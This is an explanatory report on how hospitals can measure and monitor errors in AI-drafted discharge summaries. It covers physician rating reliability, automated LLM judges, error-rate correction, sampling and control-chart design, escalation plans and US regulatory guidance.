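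The unit of counting differs too. Physicians at UCSF marked errors and merged duplicates, and would probably count "She will see a cardiologist in two weeks" as one hallucination. A detector might split it into a follow-up visit, a specialty and a date, and flag all three. This difference in counting alone could explain a large part of the sixfold gap.

Even successive studies of the same tool may not be comparable. In the later Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reviewers judged 4.2% of 1,000 answers at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, while the earlier figure for harmful advice was 7.8%. The two figures don't show whether the tool became more or less safe, because the 1,000 answers came only from cases in which the tool had raised a red alert about the clinician's notes, and the reviewers used a different scale.

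The seven hospitals could have run their detector on summaries of past patients before release, then on live summaries afterwards. The detector would probably have made similar mistakes both times, which would have distorted the difference between the two rates less than either rate alone. A series of live scores like Duke's can show whether quality has changed since the first month, if the graders and their way of choosing notes stay the same, but not whether it had already dropped between the last test and the first day of use.

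However, a hospital doesn't need proof that a tool's performance has declined before it acts. If physicians confirmed that even half of the flagged facts in the Epic tool's summaries were false, each summary would contain three or four false statements on average, which would be a problem regardless of how the tool scored before release.

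## How reliable physician ratings and automated judges are

If a tool's average rating falls from 4.2 to 3.9 after release, its summaries may have got worse or the raters may have become stricter. To tell which, a hospital needs to know how much ratings vary when the summaries stay the same. Researchers have measured this variation for physicians and, more recently, for automated judges, which are language models that score another model's output.

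### A nine-item form for AI summaries

PDSQI-9 is a rating form for AI summaries of patient records. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, adapted it from an older form for physicians' notes. The team came from the University of Wisconsin and other institutions, including Epic, which sells such summaries. Reviewers score eight items from 1 to 5 and answer the ninth with yes or no.

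| Item | What the reviewer judges | Reliability of five raters' average (ICC) | Agreement between single raters (α) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cited | Correct citations for each statement | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Accurate | No incorrect information | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Thorough | No relevant omissions | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Useful | Relevance to the intended reader | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Organized | Logical order and grouping | 0.79 | 0.40 |
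| Comprehensible | Clear language | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Succinct | No redundancy | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Synthesized | Facts combined into a clinical picture | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Stigmatizing | Stigmatizing language (yes or no) | – | – |
| All items | | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Each score has a written definition. A summary that omits one fact that should have prompted action gets a 3 for thoroughness, so Mrs Hall's draft can't score above 3 if it leaves out the lung nodule, however well it reads. One major fabrication lowers the accuracy score to 2. An error the model copied from a doctor's note doesn't count against the summary.

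To validate the form, the team had three language models summarise the notes of 200 patients, and told them to make mistakes in some summaries so that scores would spread across the scale. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, which took about ten minutes each. Their scores clearly separated the best summaries from the deliberately bad ones, and junior and senior physicians gave similar scores.

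The two columns of figures differ because the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) here measures the reliability of five physicians' average score, while Krippendorff's α measures agreement between individual physicians. A standard formula converts the overall ICC of 0.87 for five raters to about 0.57 for one, almost exactly the α. A hospital that has one physician rate each summary should therefore expect reliability roughly in line with the α values, including 0.39 for accuracy.

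Even those figures may overstate agreement. Raters agree more easily when some summaries are deliberately bad, and most drafts from a live tool are probably better than those. The notes were also short, at about 3,000 words per patient. When the notes were longer, thoroughness scores fell and physicians disagreed more about thoroughness.

This kind of ICC also doesn't account for constant differences in strictness between raters, so scores can shift when the raters change even if the ICC is high.

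### Agreement when most summaries are good

For two raters giving yes-or-no ratings, the chance correction described earlier is called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians each judge the same 100 summaries:

| | Second physician accepts | Second physician rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| First physician accepts | 88 | 5 |
| First physician rejects | 5 | 2 |

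Two physicians agree on 90 of 100 summaries, but each accepts 93, so they would agree on about 87% by chance alone (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. If half of the summaries had been bad and the physicians had agreed on 45 good ones and 45 bad ones, they would still have agreed on 90%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

The 90% agreement in the first case looks high because the two physicians rated nearly every summary favourably. Of the 12 summaries that at least one physician rejected, both rejected only two.

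Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh in such cases. Gwet's coefficient (the Dutch team used a version for graded scales) gives 0.89 for the same table. Gwet's coefficient is reasonable if a hospital only wants an average approval rate, but kappa gives a better warning if it wants to find the bad summaries. A hospital that switched coefficients between two tests could report a large improvement in agreement even if its physicians rated the same way in both.

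A Belgian study shows how much such figures can differ. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) asked 31 clinicians to rate summaries of 30 synthetic discharge letters. A physician at Ghent University Hospital had made the letters by altering the records of dead patients so that nobody could identify the patients. For each summary, the clinicians answered 61 questions about layout and 33 about content, then gave an overall score from 1 to 4.

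The ICC for all the layout and content answers was 0.945, but the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was only 0.36. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the gap partly to lopsided answers, since 88% of the layout answers were "yes", but averaging seems to explain most of it. If 0.945 is the reliability of the 31 clinicians' averaged answers, as the published confidence intervals suggest, a single clinician's reliability is about 0.36, the same as the median kappa.

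The overall score had an ICC of 0.776 for the average of 31 clinicians, and the same conversion gives only about 0.10 for one clinician. The average can therefore rank these summaries fairly well, but one clinician's overall score is almost no help in telling which is better. One reason may be that the summaries differed little in quality, since they all came from one model with one prompt and nearly 70% of the overall scores were "good" or "very good".

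Agreement was weakest for medication. In one case, the letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the model called it "unchanged". Only some clinicians marked this as a hallucination. Clinicians also interpreted the prompt's request for "temporary medication" differently. Rewriting such a question might settle what it means, which adding raters would not do.

### When raters share a mistake

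Raters can also agree and be wrong. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated ten AI summaries, each shown next to the physician's summary. Correctness averaged 3.56 out of 5. Cases in which the AI summary seemed to give the wrong number of days since the operation received 14 of the 17 lowest ratings and 12 of the 18 ratings of 2.

The researchers then checked the day counts against the admission, surgery and discharge dates in the record. The AI summaries were right, and the errors were the physicians' miscounts mentioned earlier. The surgeons had used the physicians' summaries as a reference and trusted the miscounts in them.

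Without those 26 ratings, the average correctness rating would have been 4.0. The surgeons also knew which text was the AI's, which may have made them more willing to blame it when the two texts disagreed.

Agreement was higher for correctness than for the other four qualities, with an ICC of 0.77 against 0.62 to 0.66. With ten cases, that difference could easily be due to chance, but raters sharing a faulty reference would also tend to produce it. If a hospital's correctness scores suddenly fall, it should check the lowest-rated summaries against the original record before blaming the tool.

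### Checking each claim against the record

Physicians' time is the main obstacle to checking summaries this carefully. *VeriFact* describes a system that automates the check in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims, as the detector in the Epic audit did.
2. The model splits the patient's notes into facts in the same way, and the software stores them in a searchable database.
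3. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions.
4. The model compares the claim with those facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

VeriFact should label Mrs Hall's creatinine value as not supported and her cardiology appointment as not addressed. It would miss the nodule, because the draft makes no claim about it. It also treats the record as true, so it would accept an error that had already spread from one note to the next.

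The Stanford team tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from the hospital courses of 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours. The reference was the majority label, with further review of disputed cases. The abstract compares VeriFact's best agreement with that reference, 92.7% for whole sentences, with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5% for single claims. For single claims in AI-written text, VeriFact agreed with the reference 88.8% of the time, about as often as two clinicians agreed with each other.

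These percentages have the same problem as the table of 100 summaries, because most claims in AI-written summaries are supported. Where at least one clinician had marked a claim "not supported", agreement between clinicians was only 34%. Selecting claims this way makes a low figure inevitable, but 34% is roughly what would result if one clinician usually objected and the other two disagreed. The clinicians' ratings are therefore least reliable as a reference for the errors a hospital most wants to count.

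VeriFact also did worse on summaries written by physicians, which contain information missing from the notes. Agreement on individual claims was 79.2%, even with the two negative labels merged. The team expects its accuracy to fall towards that level when doctors edit AI drafts, so a detector validated on drafts may raise more false alarms on the signed versions.

The measured error rate also depends on the judge's instructions. If a summary says Mrs Hall had an acute kidney injury, a doctor would accept this as a fair reading of her creatinine results even if no note used the phrase. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a judge told to reject every statement without a direct source will count such inferences as hallucinations and inflate the error rate.

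### Voting on key facts

A different method checks whether the summary contains facts chosen in advance. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the number of facts extracted per sentence differed by a factor of up to 2.6 between language models, so a rate per fact depends partly on which model splits the text into facts. The paper's method, MedFactEval, avoids this splitting. A senior physician reads the original discharge summary and chooses three facts that a good summary must include. Ten language models then vote on whether each fact appears in the AI summary, and the majority decides. A second vote determines whether the summary contradicts the fact.

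The team tested the method on 30 Stanford patients with 90 key facts, using summaries from two versions of MedAgentBrief. Seven physicians also judged whether each fact was present, and their majority vote served as the reference. For the version built on GPT-4o, the panel of models reached a kappa of 0.81 with that reference. Individual physicians, each compared with the majority of the other six, averaged 0.67.

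The panel's kappa was 15 percentage points higher than a single physician's, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 29. This is well within the team's ten-point non-inferiority margin, but doesn't quite show that the panel is better than a physician. For the version built on DeepSeek-R1, the panel's kappa was 75%, only two points higher than a single physician's. The confidence interval for that difference, −11 to 15, extends slightly past the margin, so the second result is less secure than the reported P value of below 0.001 would lead one to expect.

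Unlike VeriFact, MedFactEval can detect omissions, but only of facts that a physician chose. If Mrs Hall's doctor had also forgotten the nodule, it would be missing from the original discharge summary and probably from the three facts. Only five of the 90 test facts were follow-up actions, such as a return visit to remove a skin cancer. The kappas therefore provide little evidence about omissions like the missing repeat scan, and they don't cover the vote on contradictions.

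### Judges that fill in the rating form

An automated judge can also complete PDSQI-9. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini the notes, the summary, the form and five examples. On 40 test summaries, its scores had an ICC of 0.818 with the seven physicians' median scores. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents.

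That is a strong result, but the summaries came from the same collection as before, including the deliberately bad ones. The median difference from the physicians' scores was zero, but the differences were significantly biased in one direction. A constant bias would matter little for a trend, but it would distort a comparison of physicians' ratings before release with a judge's ratings afterwards.

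Groups of models that discussed the scores reached an ICC of at most 0.768, no better than o3-mini alone. In one example, two models agreed too quickly on a 5 for organisation, where the physicians' median was 3. The MedFactEval models vote separately, which may be why a panel helped there.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, are much more sceptical. They tested six judges with openly available weights on German texts from a university hospital. For each type of task, they took a judge that agreed well with the experts and asked what would change if it replaced them:

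- It gave a different score from the experts in 57.2% of ratings. It mostly scored accuracy and conciseness too high and thoroughness too low.
- It chose a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two discharge summaries. The experts preferred the human-written text 84.6% of the time and the judge 66.3%.
- It missed 10% of the errors that experts had rated major or critical, with a confidence interval from 5% to 18%, and it also raised many false alarms.

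The first figure overstates the problem, because a one-point difference counts as a change and experts often differ by a point too. The judge's bias toward AI drafts is more worrying. A hospital that used this judge to compare AI drafts with doctors' summaries would score the drafts higher than its own experts would. The judges also differed most from the experts on texts where the experts were unanimous, so difficult cases don't explain the disagreement.

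Giving the automated judges detailed rules for each score made their ratings less accurate, while examples helped most of them. The results may not apply to the strongest commercial models, which the team left out because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A hospital can use an imperfect detector if it knows how imperfect it is. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it leaves alone. The flags consist of false claims it catches and true claims it flags by mistake:

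observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 12% of claims, about the rate in the audit of Epic's tool. The true rate depends heavily on specificity:

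| Per 1,000 claims | Specificity 97% | Specificity 92% |
|---|---:|---:|
| False claims | 103 | 49 |
| False claims flagged | 93 | 44 |
| True claims flagged by mistake | 27 | 76 |
| All flags | 120 | 120 |
| **True error rate** | **10.3%** | **4.9%** |

A five-point drop in specificity halves the corrected error rate, because true claims so outnumber false ones that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many flags. At 88% specificity, the corrected rate would be zero.

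A small validation set gives too imprecise an estimate of specificity. The validation set in the Epic audit had 295 facts. If about 260 of those were true and the detector correctly left 97% of them unflagged, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from roughly 95% to 99%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 12%. This range ignores the uncertainty about sensitivity, which would be estimated from only about 35 false facts.

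Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when a judge is worth using. Physicians have to check some claims to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If those claims are a random sample of live output, the hospital could report the physicians' error rate without using the judge. By the paper's formula, a judge with 97% specificity in the example above improves precision about as much as doubling the number of claims physicians check. With 92% specificity, the corrected estimate is less precise than the physicians' error rate alone, however many summaries the judge scores.

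The correction still works when the true error rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both may change if the hospital switches the model that writes the summaries. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using the same calibration for two models can reverse the result of a comparison between them.

Suppose an update lowers the true error rate from 10.3% to 8%, but the new model rewords more, and the detector's specificity falls from 97% to 92%. The detector now flags 14.6% of claims. Correcting that figure with the old specificity gives an estimated error rate of 13.3%, so the update appears to have made the model worse.

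No formula can correct the results of an automated judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge on software agents that handle transactions. The judge passed a whole batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### When a judge can replace physicians

Automated judges do best on narrow questions with clear answers. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge sorted an AI's answers to questions about surgery into four categories, and its agreement with physicians had a kappa of 0.852. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* reports close agreement with clinicians' ratings of discharge summaries. Agreement was weaker for medication changes, which the clinicians may have rated less consistently.

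An automated judge that matches physicians on one question won't necessarily match them on others. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best one matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately. Once a judge has matched physicians on a hospital's own cases, the hospital could reasonably use it to take over routine checks of whether a summary's claims are in the record, or whether specified facts are in the summary. The evidence doesn't support using a judge to decide how harmful an error is, find omissions that no physician has listed, or approve summaries without human review.

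Whenever the summarising model, the judge or the instructions for either change, the hospital should recalibrate the judge by having physicians check a fresh set of its verdicts. It should do the same when the tool is first used in a new specialty or on much longer records, or when the judge moves from assessing drafts to assessing signed summaries. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) also recommends recalibrating at regular intervals, such as quarterly, because clinical guidelines change.

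Calibrating an automated judge against physicians' verdicts assumes those verdicts are correct. If two physicians would disagree about a third of the flagged claims, the judge's measured specificity depends on which of them checked the claims. Physicians should therefore measure how often they agree before the calibration, and resolve disputed claims by checking the patient's record.

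## How to design quality monitoring with physician ratings

Suppose Northfield, a hospital that discharges 400 patients a week, uses an AI tool to draft each patient's hospital course. In a retrospective test, physicians found a serious error in 5% of the drafts, meaning one that scored at least 2 on the harm scale and so could lead to additional treatment. Northfield wants to know whether the rate in routine use is also 5% and whether it stays there. It also wants to find dangerous summaries soon enough to correct them. That is a separate task, because a sample large enough to measure the rate will still miss most of the bad summaries.

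### What to rate and who rates it

Northfield could rate the drafts, the signed summaries or both. Ratings of drafts measure how well the tool works, and only these are comparable with the retrospective test, which also used drafts. Rating signed summaries measures the quality of what family doctors receive. If a hospital rated only signed summaries, its doctors' corrections could hide a failing tool until a busy week when they stopped making them.

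Reviewers at Northfield rate both the AI draft and the doctor's edited version of the same summary. Reading the record probably takes most of a reviewer's time, so rating the second version should add only a few minutes. The software has to save each draft exactly as the doctor first saw it, with the time, the model version, the instructions and a list of the documents the model received. Without that copy, nobody can tell later whether an error came from the tool or from the edit.

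The treating doctor knows things that aren't in the notes, but would be grading a text they have just signed, so Northfield also uses an independent physician with no stake in it. When signing a summary in the sample, the treating doctor answers one question: did the draft get anything important wrong that the notes wouldn't reveal? The independent physician then checks the draft and the signed text against the record, and sees the treating doctor's answer only after rating both.

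A second reviewer independently rates one summary in five, so that the hospital can measure agreement. Every three months, all the reviewers rate the same 20 old summaries again. If their scores for those unchanged texts have fallen, the reviewers have become stricter.

For the weekly count, reviewers only record whether each summary has a serious error and, if so, describe it in a sentence. A yes-or-no answer loses detail but is easy to count, and the descriptions help in looking for a cause. Reviewers also complete the longer PDSQI-9 form for ten summaries a week, to track slower changes such as summaries getting longer or less organised. At about 12 minutes per summary, a weekly sample of 50 takes ten hours.

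### Voluntary feedback and random samples

It would be much cheaper to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and wait. Over four weeks, Northfield produces 1,600 summaries. Suppose doctors rate 80 of them (5%) and give 60 a thumbs-up. The hospital might report that 75% are good, but it knows nothing about the other 1,520. Without any assumption about those, the true share of good summaries lies somewhere in this range:

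good / all ≤ true share ≤ (good + unrated) / all

The lower limit is the share of good summaries if every unrated one is bad, and the upper limit is the share if every unrated one is good. For Northfield, the limits are 60/1,600 and 1,580/1,600, or about 4% and 99%.

Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about why doctors leave ratings. The 75% figure is too low if annoyed doctors leave ratings more often than satisfied ones, and too high if most doctors don't notice the errors. We can't tell from the ratings which effect is larger.

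If a computer had picked those 80 summaries at random and doctors had rated every one, 60 thumbs-up would put the true share between about 65% and 85%. The number of ratings is the same, but the unrated summaries now differ from the rated ones only by chance. (The doctors could still be wrong about the summaries they rate.)

Random sampling loses this advantage if reviewers skip some of the sample. Suppose they complete 46 of the week's 50 ratings and find no serious error in 43. By the same formula, between 86% and 94% of the drafts in that sample are sound, before allowing for sampling error. The four missing ratings could well be for the longest records, which tired reviewers put off, so Northfield follows up on them instead of substituting easier cases.

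Some groups are too small for a random sample to cover well. If 4% of patients had been in intensive care, a sample of 50 would include about two of them. Northfield has reviewers rate eight more summaries for these patients each week but reports them separately, because adding them to the main count would make the tool look worse or better than it is for the average patient.

The buttons are still worth having, because a complaint can reveal a specific fault, as it did with the missing pathology reports in Brussels. Northfield treats complaints as fault reports and doesn't calculate a rate from them.

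### How many ratings are enough

Suppose reviewers rate 100 drafts and none has an error that could cause permanent harm. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. A clean result rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At Northfield, 3% would be 12 patients a week. The upper limit on the true rate after a clean run is about 3 divided by the number of ratings, so lowering it to 0.5% would take 600 clean ratings, or 12 weeks' work.

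Northfield needs about 150 ratings, or three weeks of sampling, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of serious errors from 5% to 10%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 820 ratings, or 16 weeks. Both figures are for a test that looks only for a rise and has a 5% risk of a false alarm. They also assume that the baseline error rate is exactly 5%. If that rate was estimated from a sample of test ratings, detecting a doubling would take about 340 ratings in the test and another 340 in live use.

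Many hospitals follow such rates on a control chart, which plots each week's result against a limit that chance alone would rarely cross. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the baseline:

0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 50) = 0.142

With 50 ratings a week, the chart signals only when more than about 14% of the rated drafts have serious errors, which means at least eight drafts. If the true rate doubles to 10%, a typical week has five, too few for a signal. The chart would take about eight weeks on average to signal, and by then doctors would have received about 160 more drafts with serious errors than at the old rate. The lower limit is below zero, so even a week with no serious errors can't show that the tool has improved.

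Northfield can add a second rule that counts errors over three weeks, with a lower threshold:

| Rule | Average time between false alarms at 5% | Chance of a signal within three weeks at 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 8 of 50 in one week | 6 years | 32% |
| At least 12 of 150 in three weeks | 40 weeks | 83% |

The second rule is far more sensitive but will raise a false alarm more than once a year. That rate is acceptable if a physician responds to an alarm by first reading the 12 drafts and looking for a common cause, but it is too high for an alarm to switch the tool off automatically.

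Neither rule helps much with rare, very dangerous errors. If two summaries a week could cause permanent harm, a weekly sample of 50 from 400 would include one about once a month.

### Stanford's three layers

Ratings also come too late for some faults. If the data feed stops sending progress notes at midnight, reviewers may not notice for days, while software could raise an alarm within minutes. Stanford divides its monitoring into three layers, and Northfield could copy the arrangement with measures suited to summaries:

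| Layer | What Stanford tracks | What Northfield could track |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Response times, failed requests, number of records processed | The same, plus drafts written without the previous day's progress note |
| Performance | Clinicians' agreement with the output, scores on a reference set, unsupported claims in chat summaries | Serious errors in drafts and signed summaries |
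| Impact | How often people open or copy the output, follow-up actions, time saved, cost | Doctors' writing time, and how soon family doctors receive the summary |

The performance layer is the hardest to adapt. Most of Stanford's seven routine automations look for something specific, such as patients who may be eligible for hospice care, so a clinician can simply agree or disagree. Timothy Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said in a talk that if disagreement rises, the team checks whether doctors have changed how they write notes or whether the prompt needs revising.

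Agreement is a reasonable measure for a recommendation, but less so for a summary, where a doctor may accept 19 sentences and never notice that the twentieth is wrong. Agreement also rises if clinicians stop checking, so automation bias would look like an improvement. Shah and colleagues also could not report performance figures for some of Stanford's automations, which the hospital had launched before it collected feedback consistently.

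An automated monthly report compared hallucination rates for three of the models behind ChatEHR and led to a recommendation to stop using GPT-4o mini, which had a much higher rate than the other two. Differences in case difficulty may explain part of the gap, because the system chooses a model partly by the length of the patient's record. The recommendation was still sensible because GPT-4o mini was already old.

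Stanford makes a fairer comparison by rerunning a reference set for each fixed task when a model changes. Each set contains real patients' records, the prompt, and answers that clinicians have checked. The team also periodically re-extracts data for some of the same patients and compares them with the original copy. If the data have changed, the problem is in the data feed or in how staff document care, and a new model won't fix it.

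Northfield could build such a set from 100 past stays, using the notes as they stood when the tool would have written each draft. It should rerun the set monthly and after announced updates, because the supplier may also make unannounced changes. A sudden shift in scores with the same prompt and records would strongly suggest such a change, though identical scores wouldn't rule one out.

A hundred cases are too few to reliably detect small differences. In the earlier example, the update corrected eight drafts and introduced errors in three. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The three drafts with new errors are more informative than the score. If all three omit a follow-up scan, Northfield should keep the old version until somebody finds out why.

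Stanford adds clinicians' corrections from live use to its reference sets, which keeps the sets relevant but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Northfield could keep the original 100 cases unchanged and score newer ones separately. The developers shouldn't refine their prompt on either group, because the scores would then improve even if live drafts didn't.

### Automated screening of every summary

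To find more of the dangerous summaries, a hospital can have software check all of them and pass the suspicious ones to physicians. Kellogg and colleagues recommend this arrangement, with frequent, cheap automated screening and less frequent human review of flagged cases.

At Northfield, the screening software compares each claim in a draft summary with the record. It also applies a few fixed rules written by physicians. One rule is that if a scan report recommends a repeat scan, the summary must mention it. That rule would have caught the omission of Mrs Hall's nodule, as long as the software had received the CT report.

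With a 5% rate, 20 of the week's 400 drafts have a serious error. Suppose the screen catches 16 of them and also flags 38 of the other 380. Physicians who read the 54 flagged drafts would find 16 serious errors, compared with two or three in the random sample. If the screen runs before the doctor signs, the warning can appear next to the draft, but doctors may stop reading warnings when more than two-thirds of them are false.

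Northfield still needs the random sample because the screen misses four bad drafts a week, and only a sample that includes unflagged drafts can reveal them. It would find one of these misses only about once every two weeks, so it would need months to learn how often the screen fails. Northfield also has to report the two sets of results separately, because a dashboard that combined the flagged drafts with the random ones would show a serious error rate of about 17%, more than three times the true figure.

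From 2017 to 2021, clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England graded an average of 47 discharge summaries a month, spending 8 minutes 35 seconds on each. Doctors had written these summaries without AI. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* reports using the 1,876 graded examples to train and test a version of Llama 4, an openly available model from Meta. The model had to predict whether clinicians would call each of three sections "perfect".

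| Section | Graded "perfect" by clinicians | Model's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions for the family doctor | 69.5% | 93.2% |
| Medication changes | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| Advice for patients and carers | 59.7% | 91.7% |

The model then graded all 107,000 summaries from the period in about 14 minutes. With 47 summaries a month, chance alone could move the monthly result for the actions section by about 13 percentage points either way. With 1,000 a month, that falls to about three points. An apparent dip in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared in the larger sample, so the original project could easily have spent time explaining a random fluctuation.

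The Salford team argues that a grader used to follow trends doesn't need perfect accuracy, which is fair if its error rates stay constant. For the actions section, the grader correctly classified 95.1% of perfect texts and 89.6% of the others, so a true change of ten percentage points in the share of perfect texts would appear as about 8.5. But if doctors start writing in a style that the grader misjudges, a larger sample will reduce the noise in the trend without correcting the bias.

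The result is weak for medication changes, the section where a bad grader could do Northfield the most harm. The trained model was 85.4% accurate, while calling every text perfect would have been about 90% accurate if the test cases resembled the rest. The published figures for this section are also inconsistent. The model's sensitivity of 97.1% and specificity of 73.0% would require an AUROC of at least 0.71, but the paper reports 0.672, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from different data.

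The model also had access only to the text of the summary, not the patient's record. It can learn that clear instructions to a family doctor get good grades, but it can't determine that Mrs Hall's creatinine was 2.1 and not 1.2. AI drafts tend to be fluent even when they are wrong, so such a grader would probably be less useful for them than for the hurried notes it was trained on. Northfield could use one to check that sections are complete and clear, and check accuracy with tools that have access to the record.

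### Monitoring each task or a shared ability

Northfield may soon have a dozen AI tools and would struggle to find ten hours of physicians' time for each. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring abilities that several tools share, such as summarisation, which would let the hospital combine ratings from those tools.

They illustrate the idea with an imagined hospital that uses AI to write hospital course summaries, notes from recorded visits and discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find missing information in all three, but too rarely in any one to raise an alarm. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then adds a step that shortens the input, which fixes the problem in all three tools.

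Pooling ratings across tools makes it easier to detect a fault that affects all of them. Three tools with 50 ratings each provide 150 ratings a week. If the serious error rate doubles from 5% to 10% in all three, a rule that signals at 12 or more serious errors in 150 ratings has an 83% chance of signalling that week, while each tool's own weekly chart has a 12% chance. If only the hospital-course tool's rate doubles, the combined rate rises to 6.7%, and the pooled rule signals in only about three weeks out of ten. When it does signal, someone still has to work out which tool is responsible.

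Kellogg and colleagues blame overfitting on prompts, context and workflow, but these differ from one task to another. A fault in the model itself will probably affect every tool built on it, while a change in how one ward writes its notes may affect only one. The harm from an omission also depends on the document. If a discharge summary leaves out the need for a repeat scan, the family doctor may never order it, but a doctor who leaves it out of a visit note may still remember it.

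Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses need their own monitoring, and that nobody has settled how often to test or what error rate should trigger action. No trial has tested their proposal. Northfield could reasonably combine the two approaches by using the same error definitions for every summarising tool and keeping a separate chart for each, plus a combined chart for faults the tools share. This would still miss prompts that clinicians write for themselves and never report. Kellogg and colleagues suggest reducing the number of unreported prompts by rewarding staff who register them.

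### Acting on a bad result

A chart is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Kellogg and colleagues advise hospitals to decide in advance who diagnoses a decline and who needs to hear about it, including when to take a model offline. Northfield's plan might look like this:

| Finding | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error in a signed summary | Reviewing physician | Call the treating team the same day and send the family doctor a correction |
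| 12 serious errors in 150 drafts | Physician in charge of the tool | Read all 12 within a week and look for a common cause |
| 8 in 50, or two permanent-harm errors with the same cause | Chief medical officer | Suspend the tool on the affected wards until someone finds the cause |
| Worse results on the reference set | Head of clinical software | Keep or restore the earlier version |

The first row means reviewers have to work quickly. If they rate Mrs Hall's summary six weeks after she leaves, they can record that it omitted her nodule, but her family doctor will have lost half of the three months before the repeat scan. Northfield's reviewers therefore rate summaries within two working days of discharge.

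When a rate rises, the physician in charge should first use the 20 old summaries to check whether the reviewers have become stricter, and then check whether more long-stay patients have come in. The next checks are the data feed and the model version. Kellogg and colleagues point out that a better prompt or a change in document retrieval may be enough to fix some problems, and that errors caused by how people use the tool may call for training or a clearer screen. A repair for one tool may not work for another, so Northfield reruns the reference set for each.

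Suspending a tool is harder if doctors have got used to it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise, and recommend regular work without AI. Northfield could withhold the AI draft for a random 5% of stays, so that doctors write those 20 summaries a week themselves. This would keep them in practice. Reviewers could also rate some of these summaries alongside the AI-assisted ones to see whether the AI-assisted ones are still better, which a chart of AI errors can't show.

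### CHAI's guidance

Hospitals may find less ready-made guidance than they expect. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, has published guidance specifically for AI discharge summaries. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends collecting physicians' ratings with PDQI-9, the older form from which researchers developed PDSQI-9. It also recommends comparing the ratings across patient groups, in case the AI tool works less well for some.

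For automated testing, it recommends DocLens, which extracts facts from an expert's summary and from the AI's, then checks how many of the expert's facts the AI included and how many of the AI's facts the expert's summary supports. It advises against older measures that count matching words, and treats BERTScore as optional because the score is hard to interpret for a single summary. These choices are sensible for testing before release, but in live use there is usually no expert summary to compare with unless the hospital pays a physician to write one. DocLens therefore suits Northfield's reference set better than its weekly sample.

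CHAI's framework has headings for how often to monitor each measure, whether the developer or the hospital is responsible, and when one should notify the other, but the entries are blank. The whole section on methods and measures after deployment is also blank. A hospital can use CHAI's advice to choose a rating form, but it must set its own sample size and thresholds and decide how to respond to the results.

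### Medical-device law and rules for record software

In the United States, a tool like Northfield's probably doesn't count as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency applies four conditions:

1. The software doesn't process medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
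2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The guidance includes software for patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among its examples of what can meet the third condition. However, neither of the specific programs it describes writes an account of a whole hospital stay. One suggests assessments before discharge, and the other collects possible instructions and medicines to help a professional prepare the papers.

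Other exclusions may apply. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two agency officials, lists separate exclusions for electronic patient records and for software that stores or displays data. A tool that summarizes notes without making recommendations might fit one of those better.

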